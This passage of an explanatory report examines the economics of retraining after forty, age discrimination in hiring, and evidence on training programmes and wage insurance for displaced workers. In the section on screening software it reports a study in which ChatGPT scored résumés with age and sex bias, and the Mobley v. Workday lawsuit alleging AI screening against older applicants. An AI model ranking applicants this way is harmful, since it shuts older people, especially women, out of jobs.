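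The 45-year-old ends up $174,000 worse off than the 30-year-old. Having fifteen fewer years to benefit accounts for $99,000 of the gap, and higher pay in the old occupation accounts for the other $75,000, so higher pay is almost as large an obstacle as age. A 45-year-old who earned $80,000 would come out $83,000 ahead. Someone earning $80,000 needs about eleven years to recover the cost, and someone earning $130,000 needs nineteen.

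This calculation applies to people who still have a job. A displaced 45-year-old has already lost her old salary, so the income she gives up by retraining is what she could earn in the best job available without it. If that job paid $90,000, the course would cost her $155,000 and she would come out $68,000 ahead. She would then earn $105,000, which is still $25,000 less than before she lost her job.

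Shorter or part-time courses change the result even more. If the 55-year-old could study in the evenings and keep the job, the course would cost $20,000 and take up some free time, against a gain of up to $128,000. Working longer also helps, but less. Retiring at 68 instead of 65 would raise the 45-year-old's surplus from $8,000 to about $32,000, but the 55-year-old would still lose about $55,000 on the full-time course.

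If AI makes the new skill worthless after ten years, the gain is $128,000 at every age, and the full-time course no longer pays for itself even at 30. Workers of any age who expect AI to keep changing the job market should therefore prefer several short courses to one long one.

People seem to behave roughly as this arithmetic predicts. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2010 study by Brzozowski and Crossley, which found that older people who lost jobs were less likely than younger ones to retrain, move house or change occupation. The same pattern would appear if older people were turned away from courses or thought they were too old to learn, so the finding doesn't prove that the arithmetic is the reason.

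Employers make a similar calculation. In Bartal and colleagues' model, firms create fewer jobs for people near retirement because they expect less profit from hiring them. This alone makes losses rise steadily with age, even when differences in skill are removed from the model.

### Learning to use new tools

Older people may also take longer to learn new ways of working. Scores on tests of mental speed and reasoning usually peak in early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold up much longer. But test scores are a poor guide to how fast an experienced accountant can learn to check an AI agent's work, a task where knowing the subject helps.

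Most of the evidence on age and AI is about who uses it. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College cites a survey in which 18% of workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, and another in which 42% of senior decision makers aged 55 and over did. Both surveys found much higher rates among people in their thirties and forties. On this evidence, a 42-year-old belongs to one of the groups that use AI most, and any problem with adoption starts at about fifty.

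The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between 18% and 42% is hard to interpret. It may mean that the kind of job a person has matters as much as age. The figures are also somewhat old, since the brief cites publications from 2024 and 2025. Manning and Aguirre report that the share of American workers using language models rose from 30% to 38% in the year to December 2025.

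Attitudes to AI could also slow learning. In a survey by AARP, an American organisation for people over fifty, 28% of workers aged 55 and over saw AI only as a threat and 18% only as an opportunity. According to research cited in the Boston brief, when personal computers spread, pressure to use them may have led some older workers to retire early, while those comfortable with them tended to work longer.

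None of these figures measures how fast people learn. A better test would be to give people of different ages in the same occupation the same tool and training, and record how long each took to reach a set standard. Kogan and colleagues found that labour-augmenting technology reduced the earnings of workers over 35 but not those of younger workers. This is consistent with older workers learning more slowly, but equally consistent with their having more existing skill to lose or less reason to learn.

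That last possibility depends heavily on how long the tool takes to learn. If an AI tool takes 100 hours to learn and then saves an hour a week, the user recovers the time after about two years, which is worthwhile for nearly anyone under sixty. A professional of 45 has ample time to benefit, even if an eighteen-month course in a new occupation would not be worthwhile.

### Bills, insurance, pensions and place

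A course that pays off over twenty years may still be unaffordable now. A household might spend $7,000 a month, mostly on a mortgage and two children. If one parent loses a job, the other brings home $3,500 a month, and they have $45,000 in savings, the savings would last about thirteen months, leaving aside unemployment benefits. The eighteen-month course would require $63,000 for living costs beyond the remaining income, plus $20,000 in fees, so the household would be $38,000 short. A couple with the same income and savings but no children or mortgage, spending $4,500 a month, would need $38,000 from savings and could pay for the course.

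Manning and Aguirre cite a Danish study in which families cut their spending by 30% of the income they lost after a displacement. Savings can also affect what kind of job people take. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2024 study by Figueiredo and colleagues in which displaced workers were 19% less likely to have a permanent job within a year and 12% less likely after five years. The drop was much smaller for people who received a lump sum, and the money helped those with little cash twice as much. Longer unemployment benefits and severance pay both seem to do little for wages in the next job. A nine-week benefit extension in Austria raised those wages by only 0.5%, and a German study found that longer benefits lowered them.

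Evidence on mortgages and dependants is much thinner, so it is hard to say how many people they hold back. But moving house for work can raise mortgage payments. An American who borrowed $400,000 over thirty years at a fixed 3% pays about $1,690 a month. If new loans cost 6%, borrowing the same amount for a new house would cost about $2,400 a month, or about $8,500 more a year, on top of the cost of selling one house and buying another. People who rent or have paid off their mortgage don't face this increase.

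Health insurance makes changing occupation harder mainly in the United States, where many people get it through an employer. Federal law generally lets people who leave an employer with at least twenty staff keep its insurance for up to eighteen months, but they may have to pay the whole premium. They can also buy a policy themselves. Either way, a parent who retrains or becomes self-employed has to cover a cost the employer used to pay. Most Americans don't qualify for Medicare, the public insurance programme, until they are 65.

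Pension rules can keep people at work when they would rather stop. *Job Loss and Retirement* (Nassal, 2025) finds that Germans who lost their jobs when a workplace closed retired later than similar people who did not, mainly because they didn't qualify for an early pension. They still ended up with smaller pensions and a lower lifetime income. Age 65 in the retraining example is therefore not a fixed limit, since some displaced people can't afford to retire when they had planned and will have more years to recoup the cost of a course. Leenders and Wallenius find that the effect of displacement on employment in Germany grows with age until workers get close to retirement.

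Where people live affects whether they need to change occupation. In Bleakley and Lin's study, which Manning and Aguirre review, workers displaced by plant closings were somewhat less likely to change occupation in more densely populated areas, probably because another employer nearby needed the same skills. Being able to move also helps. In a 2020 study by Gathmann and colleagues, a mass layoff reduced employment among workers aged 51 to 65 by 3.4 percentage points four years later. It had almost no lasting effect on workers under fifty, who moved more readily to other places. But Athey and colleagues found very little moving in Sweden at any level of loss, so it isn't certain that younger people generally recover by moving.

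### People in midlife may move less because they chose well

All these explanations assume that obstacles keep mobility low after forty, but people may also move less because they have found work that suits them. Shin (2021), in *Occupation Specificity and the Decline in the Aggregate Job Separation Rate*, raises the same question about the long decline in the rate at which Americans move from work into unemployment.

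The ages at which people stop moving support the view that they stay because they chose well. Jung and Kuhn find that the share of Americans who move straight to another employer each month falls from about 5% to about 1%, mostly between the ages of 20 and 30, then stays nearly flat over the next 25 years of working life. If people stopped moving mainly because they had too few years left to recover the cost, the rate should keep falling through the forties. The data cover 1980 to 2007 and count changes of employer, many of which are not changes of occupation. However, the chance of changing occupation also falls most before the late thirties.

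The distance people move when they change occupation also shrinks early in their careers. Among the German graduates whom Gathmann and Schönberg followed, ten years of work reduced the average distance by 0.16, or about 70% of a standard deviation, with most of the fall in the first five years. They attribute this to people finding better matches over time and building up skills that would be wasted in a very different job, and the data fit both explanations.

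Shin's evidence suggests there is a barrier to changing occupation. In American survey data, pay falls after unemployment mostly for people who change occupation, and it falls further if their old occupation required more training. Shin builds a model in which occupations come to need more specific training, as American ones have since the 1970s. Workers in the model become less willing to leave their jobs and accept lower pay for the same output, because they would lose more by changing occupation. The model accounts for about 60% of the decline in moves from work into unemployment. Shin does not observe people accepting lower pay, which is a prediction of the model.

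A good choice can also become a barrier without the worker noticing, because outdated skills may do little harm until a layoff. A 48-year-old editor who hasn't applied for a job in fifteen years may be content but still face a large pay cut if the publisher shuts down.

Job applications would help distinguish the two explanations. If 45-year-olds in exposed occupations rarely apply for other kinds of work, they are probably staying by choice or expect to be refused. If they apply about as often as 30-year-olds but get fewer offers, something other than choice is keeping them there. Researchers could also check whether people leave an occupation when its pay falls. Someone who is there by choice should leave once another job would pay more, so researchers would need to know what each person could earn elsewhere, which is the hardest part to measure.

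To test whether cost keeps mid-career professionals from changing occupation, a government could offer a paid course, or a temporary supplement to a lower wage, to a randomly chosen half of a group of them. If the offer led many more 45-year-olds to change occupation, and they were still glad of it some years later, cost had been holding them back. If hardly any accepted, most probably wanted to stay in their occupation.

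## How employers treat older applicants

If a 45-year-old applies for the same jobs as a 30-year-old and gets fewer offers, the reason may be employers' prejudice or differences in the applicants' records, which are rarely the same. Researchers studying real applications usually can't see everything the employer saw, so it is hard for them to separate the two. Economists get round this by inventing applicants, which lets them control what the employer sees.

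### How an audit experiment separates age from skill

In an audit experiment, researchers write fictitious job applications with similar schooling and experience, assign each an age at random, and send them to employers with real vacancies. They then count callbacks, which are positive replies such as interview invitations. Because the ages are random, differences in qualifications can't explain why one age group gets more callbacks.

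Age is harder to test with fictitious résumés than race or sex, because a 50-year-old's résumé has to account for twenty more years than a 30-year-old's. Carlsson and Eriksson (2017), in *The effect of age and gender on labor demand*, tried three ways of handling those years. Some older applicants had a full history of relevant work, which gave them more experience than their younger rivals. Others listed only the last ten years, which left the employer to guess about the rest. A third group had spent the earlier years in unrelated, unskilled work. The chance of a callback fell by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.43 percentage points per year of age respectively, figures too close to tell apart.

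### The age at which replies begin to fall

David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button published the largest American audit in 2019, using more than 40,000 applications for administrative, sales, janitorial and security jobs in twelve cities from applicants aged about 30, 50 or 65. Women applying for administrative jobs got callbacks from 14.4% of applications at 30, 10.3% at 50 and 7.6% at 65. In sales, the callback rate at 65 was about 36% lower than at 30 for women and 30% lower for men. Evidence of discrimination against older men was less consistent in the other jobs.

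With only three ages, the American study can't show where between 30 and 50 the decline starts. Carlsson and Eriksson gave their applicants every age from 35 to 70. They sent 6,066 applications to 2,022 Swedish employers in 2015 and 2016, for jobs such as administrative assistant, sales representative, chef and truck driver. About 8.7% got a callback. Combining that average with the estimated drops between age bands gives rough callback rates for each band:

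| Age | Callback rate | Applications needed per callback |
|---|---|---|
| 35–43 | 17% | 6 |
| 44–52 | 9% | 11 |
| 53–61 | 6% | 17 |
| 62–70 | 3% | 34 |

*Source: calculated from Carlsson and Eriksson's estimates.*

*Age discrimination in hiring decisions* (Carlsson and Eriksson, 2019), the version of the study published two years later, puts the start of the steep fall in callbacks in the early forties. The exact age is uncertain because the study had only about 85 applications for each combination of age and sex. It also had no applicants under 35, so it could not detect a decline that began earlier. The fall was steeper for women, at 0.57 points a year compared with 0.38 for men. Employers in a separate survey said they considered workers old from 54, about ten years after the steep fall in callbacks began.

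*Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, by Lippens, Neyt and Baert, summarises audits from many countries. Older applicants, typically around 50, got about 34% fewer positive replies than younger ones, typically around 30. The reduction was about a half in Europe and a third in the United States, although the American studies used older applicants than the European ones. Lippens and colleagues suggest that stronger job protection and fixed retirement ages may make European employers more cautious, but say nobody has established the reason.

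### Professional posts

Audit experiments have mostly covered clerical, sales and service jobs. Carlsson and Eriksson left out jobs that require a degree because employers often look those candidates up online, where invented applicants have no profile, and because such applications need tailoring to each vacancy. Lippens and colleagues warn that little is known about senior positions.

The best evidence on professionals comes from *Prime Years, Hidden Bias* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 14 million real applications to about 452,000 vacancies on a Chinese website for well-paid, mostly white-collar jobs between 2018 and 2021. Recruiters on the site first see a short card with the applicant's age, education, years of experience, job title and current employer, then choose whether to open the full résumé. Because the researchers could see nearly everything the recruiters saw,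 they could compare applicants for the same job who differed by a single year of age.

Between the ages of 31 and 50, each extra year lowered the chance that a recruiter would open an applicant's résumé by about 1.5%, and the chance of a callback once it was opened by 1.7%. Over ten years, this would leave a 45-year-old with roughly 27% fewer callbacks than a similar 35-year-old. The age penalty was smaller in managerial jobs and in jobs that required more education or experience, so age would reduce callbacks by less than average for a senior finance manager applying for another senior post.

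Findings from China may not apply to other countries. Employers there may legally state age limits, women in white-collar jobs could retire at 55 when the study took place, and people speak of a "curse of 35" in careers. Yu and colleagues excluded the few advertisements on the site that gave an age limit.

Austrian employers also used to state age limits openly, until a ban took effect in July 2004. Ziegler (2026), in *Too Old for This Job?*, examined about 920,000 vacancies that employers had listed with the public employment service from 2000 to 2004. About a third gave a maximum age, and the average maximum was 44. Several kinds of office work had some of the strictest limits:

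| Occupation group | Vacancies with a maximum age | Average maximum, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 53% | 39.1 |
| Business and administration professionals | 52% | 41.4 |
| Information technology professionals | 49% | 43.0 |
| Administrative and commercial managers | 50% | 44.4 |
| Teaching professionals | 20% | 43.5 |
| Health professionals | 18% | 48.2 |

*Source: Ziegler.*

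A 45-year-old accountant in Austria would have been too old for many of these jobs. The figures are more than twenty years old, though, and only about 6% of the vacancies on the job board asked for higher secondary schooling or a degree.

The pattern is different in China, where age limits in job advertisements were more common for physically demanding and lower-skilled jobs, according to research summarised in RFBerlin's *Too Old to Apply for a Job?* Whether managers and other professionals face more or less age discrimination than clerks or manual workers may therefore depend on the country. An audit study using invented applications from experienced accountants or analysts would help to settle this, but the applicants would need convincing online profiles and references.

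### Prejudice, guesses about skill and expected years of service

Older applicants can have a low callback rate for several reasons, and each would produce a different pattern. If recruiters dislike older people, more information about an applicant's ability should not help much. If they assume that older people have outdated skills or learn slowly, evidence to the contrary should narrow the callback gap, and the gap should be widest where skills change fastest. If they worry that an older person will soon retire, the gap should be small at 45 and grow towards retirement, especially in jobs with long training.

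Expected years of service can't explain much of the penalty applicants face in their forties. A 45-year-old has about twenty years of work left, longer than most new hires stay with one employer, yet the Swedish callback rate nearly halves between the youngest age band and the next. It falls by a similar proportion with each later band, so the penalty doesn't suddenly grow near retirement.

There is more evidence that employers' beliefs about skill play a role. Ziegler compared the Austrian age limits with how quickly the skills listed in American job advertisements changed between 2007 and 2019. In occupations where skills changed one standard deviation faster, employers set the maximum age about 1.2 years lower. The Swedish employers thought that flexibility, ambition and the ability to learn new tasks declined with age, and Carlsson and Eriksson believe these worries start with workers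 in their forties.

But two résumé details that might have eased those worries did not reduce older applicants' disadvantage. Half of Carlsson and Eriksson's applicants wrote that they enjoyed taking courses to improve their skills, which made no difference at any age, perhaps because employers ignored a stock phrase. Being in work or only briefly unemployed helped everyone, but it didn't help older applicants more. Being out of work for a year or longer lowered the callback rate by 1.8 percentage points, about as much as being four years older.

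Hiring after the Austrian ban on age limits suggests that many employers had been too pessimistic about older applicants. Ziegler compared jobs whose employers had tended to set strict age limits with jobs whose employers had not. Among jobs that would have had a limit of 45 or lower, the share of applicants over 45 rose by about six percentage points and the share of hires over 45 by almost three. Employers took no longer to fill these jobs, and there was no measurable change in the new hires' pay, how long they stayed or how often they had long sickness absences. These results cover only the people hired, so employers may still have been right about some of the applicants they turned down.

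Yu and colleagues think dislike of older workers explains much of the age penalty in China. The penalty remained when they compared applicants whose cards were identical except for age. Skills hardly change in a year, but recruiters were 3.2% less likely to open the résumé of an applicant aged 40 than of one aged 39, and 4.7% less likely at 50 than at 49. Both drops are two to three times the usual yearly penalty. However, a recruiter who receives dozens of applications might use a round number as a quick filter without disliking older workers.

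In an experiment by the economist Dalle, a hiring subsidy for older applicants reduced their chances because recruiters took it as a sign of weaker physical and technological skills. A subsidy should still persuade an employer whose only doubt is whether an older worker is worth the cost.

### Why career changers have it harder

Career changers often have to persuade employers who don't know them. An editor who moves into marketing at the same publisher is judged by managers who have seen her work for years and don't need to guess from her age whether she can learn. At another company, the recruiter knows her only from her application, and much of her experience counts for little because it is specific to editing. The recruiter may compare her with a 27-year-old who has the same amount of marketing experience and expects less pay.

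Baert, Norga and colleagues (2015), in *Getting Grey Hairs in the Labour Market*, tested how the extra years on an older applicant's résumé affect callbacks from employers in Belgium, using applicants aged 38, 44 and 50. Older applicants got fewer callbacks if they had spent the additional years out of work or in a different field, but not if they had spent them in the occupation they were applying for.

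Carlsson and Eriksson, however, found that unrelated experience reduced callbacks in Sweden no more than relevant experience did. The studies covered different jobs and countries, which may explain the conflict. In both, the applicants with unrelated experience also had relevant experience, at least ten years of it in the Swedish study. Someone leaving accounting at 48 to become a data analyst may have none, so a career changer of that age probably needs more than the Swedish figure of about eleven applications per callback.

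A short course might partly make up for the missing experience. *Discrimination against older workers in training and hiring* (Cahuc, Hervelin and Uhlendorff, 2025) describes a planned experiment, registered in February 2025, that would send applications from people of different ages to vocational courses and then to employers. Only some of the applicants to employers would have completed the training. But the courses are for low-skilled work, so even clear results would be weak evidence about professionals.

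The wording of job advertisements can discourage older people from applying. In *Help Really Wanted?*, Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2022) posted advertisements with randomly varied wording drawn from real ones. Phrases that matched stereotypes about age reduced applications from people over forty, even when the phrases didn't mention age. The researchers estimate that such wording can reduce the hiring of older people about as much as direct discrimination does. In Austria, Ziegler found that employers who had set strict age limits began to use more words associated with youth after the ban.

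### What the law covers

Before the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, nearly 60% of American job advertisements stated an age requirement. The Act protects workers aged forty and over in hiring, dismissal, pay and promotion, and applies to private employers with at least twenty staff. It allows employers to prefer an older worker to a younger one.

An American worker can bring two kinds of age discrimination claim. In a claim of disparate treatment, the worker must show that the employer would have decided differently if not for the worker's age. In a claim of disparate impact, the worker challenges a rule that looks neutral but harms older people more, and doesn't have to prove intent. That claim fails if the employer has a reasonable basis for the rule other than age.

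Outside applicants have weaker protection than employees in parts of the country. In *Kleber v. CareFusion*, a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job that asked for three to seven years' experience and no more. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. The appeals court covering Florida, Georgia and Alabama had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Under these rulings, a career changer must therefore prove that an employer treated age as the deciding factor, usually without seeing how the employer chose.

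An EU directive adopted in 2000 requires every member state to ban direct and indirect age discrimination against job applicants of any age. But it lets member states allow some age limits, such as a maximum hiring age where a job needs long training and the employer needs a reasonable period of service before retirement. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 also covers all ages, but employers can defend even direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. They have no such general defence for direct race or sex discrimination.

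Rejected applicants seldom use these rights. In Austria, the body that hears such complaints received a total of six about age discrimination in hiring in 2022 and 2023. Applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down, and if the employer can show that it would not have hired them anyway, the compensation is at most €500. Ziegler notes that earlier studies found age-discrimination laws helped older people keep their jobs but did not increase hiring, and sometimes reduced it. Banning age limits in advertisements may have worked better because anyone can see whether an advertisement breaks the law.

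### Software that ranks applicants

Employers increasingly use software to sort applications before a person reads them. Software trained on an employer's past choices can learn to favour younger applicants if the employer favoured them. Deleting the date of birth doesn't solve this, because the graduation year and the length of the work history also reveal an applicant's approximate age.

In one well-known case that did not involve AI, the tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. An applicant discovered this by sending the same application twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later birth date. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

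Language models may treat age differently in men and women. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan had ChatGPT write and score résumés. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and gave older men the highest ratings. A model with this bias could help a 55-year-old man and hurt a woman of the same age. The Swedish employers also penalised age more in women. But ChatGPT was scoring résumés it had written, so the result may not apply to employers' ranking tools, which score real résumés using the employer's own settings.

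Résumé-screening software is much easier to audit than employers. A researcher with access could submit thousands of identical résumés with different ages in a day and compare the share that pass. If 30% of 35-year-olds and 21% of 50-year-olds passed, the ratio would be 0.7, below the 0.8 that American agencies treat as a warning sign in race and sex cases. Among the Swedish employers, the ratio for applicants aged 44 to 52 compared with those aged 35 to 43 was about 0.55, so a tool could be biased and still treat older people better than those employers did.

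### *Mobley v. Workday*

A major American case on automated hiring concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over forty and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

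In 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, even though it doesn't hire anyone for them. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants aged forty and over join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. They claim disparate impact. Appeals courts elsewhere have ruled against such claims by applicants, but those rulings do not bind courts in California. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

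In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). To belong to the age group, a person must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI features, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the great majority. One of the disputed features compares a résumé with the job advertisement, another measures how well an application fits the job, and a third finds past applicants for new vacancies. Each employer decides whether to switch these features on, and Workday says the employers' own recruiters make the decisions about applicants.

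Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, and most applications fail anyway, so both lists would consist mainly of rejections even if the features greatly reduced older applicants' chances. A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

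Neither side has provided one. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. Judge Lin will hear arguments on both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

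## Whether retraining and income support help people over forty

A 47-year-old who loses an editing job can train for another occupation or take the best available job at lower pay. Governments can support either choice. Economists who favour training think displaced workers' main problem is lost skill, which a course can replace. Those who favour income support think that by about fifty, retraining often costs more than it returns, and the money would do more good supplementing wages.

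Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2011), in *Policies to reduce high-tenured displaced workers’ earnings losses through retraining*, proposed federal training grants for displaced long-tenured workers, whose earnings losses can last for the rest of their lives. Supporters of training also point out that the United States has tried little of it. In *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI* (Frueh, 2025), Rachel Lipson of Harvard says the country spends about 0.1% of GDP on programmes such as training and job-search help, second to last among the OECD's mostly rich members. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, put federal spending on training vouchers at $500 million a year for about 200,000 people. That is $2,500 each, an eighth of the $20,000 course fee in the earlier retraining calculation.

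The argument for income support starts from two difficulties of retraining. People need money to live on while they train, and they have to guess which occupations will be hiring when they finish, which AI makes harder. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) argue in *Wage Insurance* that temporarily topping up the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs could help them more than traditional benefits do.

### What college courses did for displaced workers over 35

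The most detailed evidence on training and age comes from Washington State. In *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2003) followed more than 65,000 people who lost jobs there in the early 1990s after at least three years with the same employer. They matched earnings records for 1987 to 2000 with the records of 25 community colleges, which offer cheap courses of up to two years. About 10,400 of these workers completed at least one course, and half of those were 35 or over.

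Older workers were less likely to enrol. About 11% of men aged 35 and over completed a course, compared with nearly 17% of younger men. But those who did enrol gained about as much from each course as younger students. The published version, *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (2005), reports that a full academic year of study raised long-term earnings by about 7% for older men and 10% for older women. The effect on earnings was negative at first, while people were re-establishing themselves in work, then became positive and grew. It showed no sign of fading over the ten years of records.

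The subject studied affected earnings gains more than the student's age did. A year of science, mathematics, health or technical trade courses raised older men's earnings by about 10% and older women's by about 21%, while a year of other subjects raised them by only 3% to 5%. Older men took nearly half of their credits in those other subjects, and older women took about two thirds.

Few students came close to completing a full year of retraining. Older men completed about 60% of a year on average, and a third of the older students stopped after one course. Even a full year would have made up only part of their lost earnings, because older displaced workers were still earning well below their old pay ten years later.

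Whether the courses were worth their cost depends on how much pay the students gave up. While enrolled, older men earned about $12,350 less per year of study than the comparison group. Some of them were probably studying because they couldn't find work, in which case the course cost them less than that. The table shows the annual return on a year of study, meaning the interest rate at which the later gains would just repay the cost.

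| Who gets the return, and the assumed cost in lost pay | Men 35 and over | Women 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| The student, full estimated loss | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| The student, half of it | 11.4% | 15.7% |
| Society, full estimated loss | 1.4% | about 4% |

*Source: Jacobson and colleagues, 2003.*

The return to society is lower than the return to students because taxpayers cover most of the cost of community colleges. If students gave up no pay while studying, society's return would be about 11%. A displaced editor who studies while applying for jobs therefore makes a much better investment than one who turns down a job to study, though both pay the same fees.

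### People who train differ from people who don't

All these figures compare people who chose to train with people who didn't, and the two groups differ in ways that earnings records don't show. Someone who signs up for a statistics course at 48 may be unusually determined and would have recovered faster than most without it, which makes training look more effective than it is. Or she may have enrolled because her job search had gone so badly that she saw no other option, which makes training look less effective than it is.

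Timing can also make retraining look more effective than it is. An analyst who normally earns $80,000 earns $50,000 in the year of a layoff, takes a course, and earns $70,000 two years later. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole $20,000 increase counts as the effect of the course, although she might have got back to $70,000 without it. Economists call the drop in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s.

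Jacobson and colleagues tested for such problems by checking whether courses seemed to affect earnings before anyone had taken them. A sound method would show no such effect, but theirs did. In the year before they lost their jobs, future students earned more than the model predicted, which suggests that the estimated gain is too high. Between losing their jobs and starting the course, they earned less than predicted, which suggests that it is too low. The researchers think their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but they could not remove the discrepancy.

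The results for older students can't be extended to people who didn't enrol. Older students have fewer years to recover the cost, so it makes sense for them to enrol only for a larger gain than a younger student would accept. They should therefore have gained more than younger students, even if older people in general learn less from a course, but the two groups gained the same. If the colleges had enrolled every displaced 50-year-old, the average gain could well have been smaller.

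Assigning course places at random would solve most of this. In Jacobs and Canedy's summary of such trials in the United States, the older ones found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and recent ten-year evaluations suggest that the training in the current federal programme didn't help either. That programme mainly serves people on low incomes, so the trials are a poor guide to what an accountant would gain.

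### Retraining people from exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records from that programme, which Congress set up under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. It compares about 108,000 periods of training with those of similar people who received only help with job search. The people in each pair left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group with similar AI exposure, and were as alike as possible in age, sex, education and other respects. The two groups had nearly the same earnings before the programme.

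In the three quarters after training, trainees from occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter more than matched comparison workers, or roughly 14%. Their gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for a highly exposed job gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed occupations.

The study counts a job as highly exposed if its tasks suit machine learning, so the 29% figure does not measure the value of learning AI skills. The most common exposed jobs that trainees had come from were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, and training for jobs like those is different from learning to supervise AI agents. The study ranks legal, computing and arts and media occupations highest for moving people into better-paid work that is also more exposed, but most of the legal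 workers were in support roles such as paralegal.

A later version with data up to 2024 is more encouraging. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues find that the earnings gain from training for people from AI-exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022 to 2024, mostly because they moved into less exposed occupations. Courses in skills that complement AI account for a smaller part of the increase. Some of it may also reflect the hiring boom of those years, since the earlier version found that training raised earnings most when employers were short of staff.

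Unlike typical professionals, these trainees earned about $40,000 a year before the programme, and Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warns against concluding that everyone should take a job-training course (Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025)). A move from cashier to nursing assistant can raise pay after a few months of study, but few courses of that length lead an analyst on $110,000 to a job that is less exposed to AI and pays as much. The researchers don't report results by age.

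Jacobs and Canedy compare outcomes by age, using 23 million records from the same programme. They score each participant on changes in pay and in how routine the person's work is, and count any improvement as a success. The success rate is 65% at ages 20 to 24, 59% at 35 to 39, 56% at 40 to 44, 53% at 50 to 54 and 47% at 60 to 64. The fall at forty is no larger than the later ones. But only about 5% of participants received any training, so these rates mostly describe how people fared after help with job search. Scores also exist for only about 1% of participants. Older people tend to have earned more before, which makes improvement harder.

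About 45% of participants returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. Jacobs and Canedy regard this as a failure to protect people from automation. But returning may be better for a displaced 50-year-old's pay if the occupation lasts, because people who stay in their occupation lose much less pay.

Programmes that involve an employer did best, with a success rate of 71% for registered apprenticeships and courses designed with an employer, compared with 58% for people who received no training. Employers choose their apprentices, so selection explains some of the difference. But an apprentice already has the job, and doesn't need to convince a sceptical recruiter that a 48-year-old can learn.

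Goldman Sachs's study of four decades of job losses gives the only long-run estimate for people in occupations that technology was shrinking. Lichtenberg reports that those who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing a job had about two percentage points more wage growth over the following decade. That is about a fifth of the nearly ten-point gap between people displaced by technology and people who had never lost a job. Those who retrained were also 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again, which may matter more to a fifty-year-old than the extra pay. The published account does not break this result down by age, and people who retrain promptly may differ from those who don't in the ways already described.

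### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance pays people who have found a new job on lower pay. The main American scheme belonged to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs because of imports or because their employer moved work abroad. Anyone the programme covered could have training and longer unemployment benefits. Workers aged fifty or over could choose wage insurance instead, which paid up to half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years:

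yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

A 53-year-old who had earned $46,000 and took a job at $38,000 would get half the $8,000 difference, or $4,000 a year. Her income would be $42,000 for two years and $38,000 after that. The payment makes a lower-paid job more attractive and gives her a reason to find one soon.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who lost a job just before turning fifty with people who lost one just after, in a sample of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. The two groups were much alike, but only the older one was eligible for wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at fifty, which draws some people out of work, so the researchers measured that effect among workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed and subtracted it.

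People eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be in work during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. In those four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young for the scheme, who earned an average of $68,630. Nearly all of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. There was no sign that people settled for worse jobs, and the effects were similar at all levels of education. The extra tax the government collected and the unemployment benefits it saved added up to more than the scheme cost.

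Most of the displaced workers changed industry, but those with wage insurance did so no more often than those without it. Supporters had hoped that the insurance would tide people over while they learned a new industry from the bottom. Hyman and colleagues suggest that fifty may be late in a career for such a move. If so, a scheme for 42-year-olds might work differently.

Schemes in Canada and Germany had much weaker results, probably because of their rules. Canada paid 75% of the gap between old and new earnings, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work again took longer than that. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

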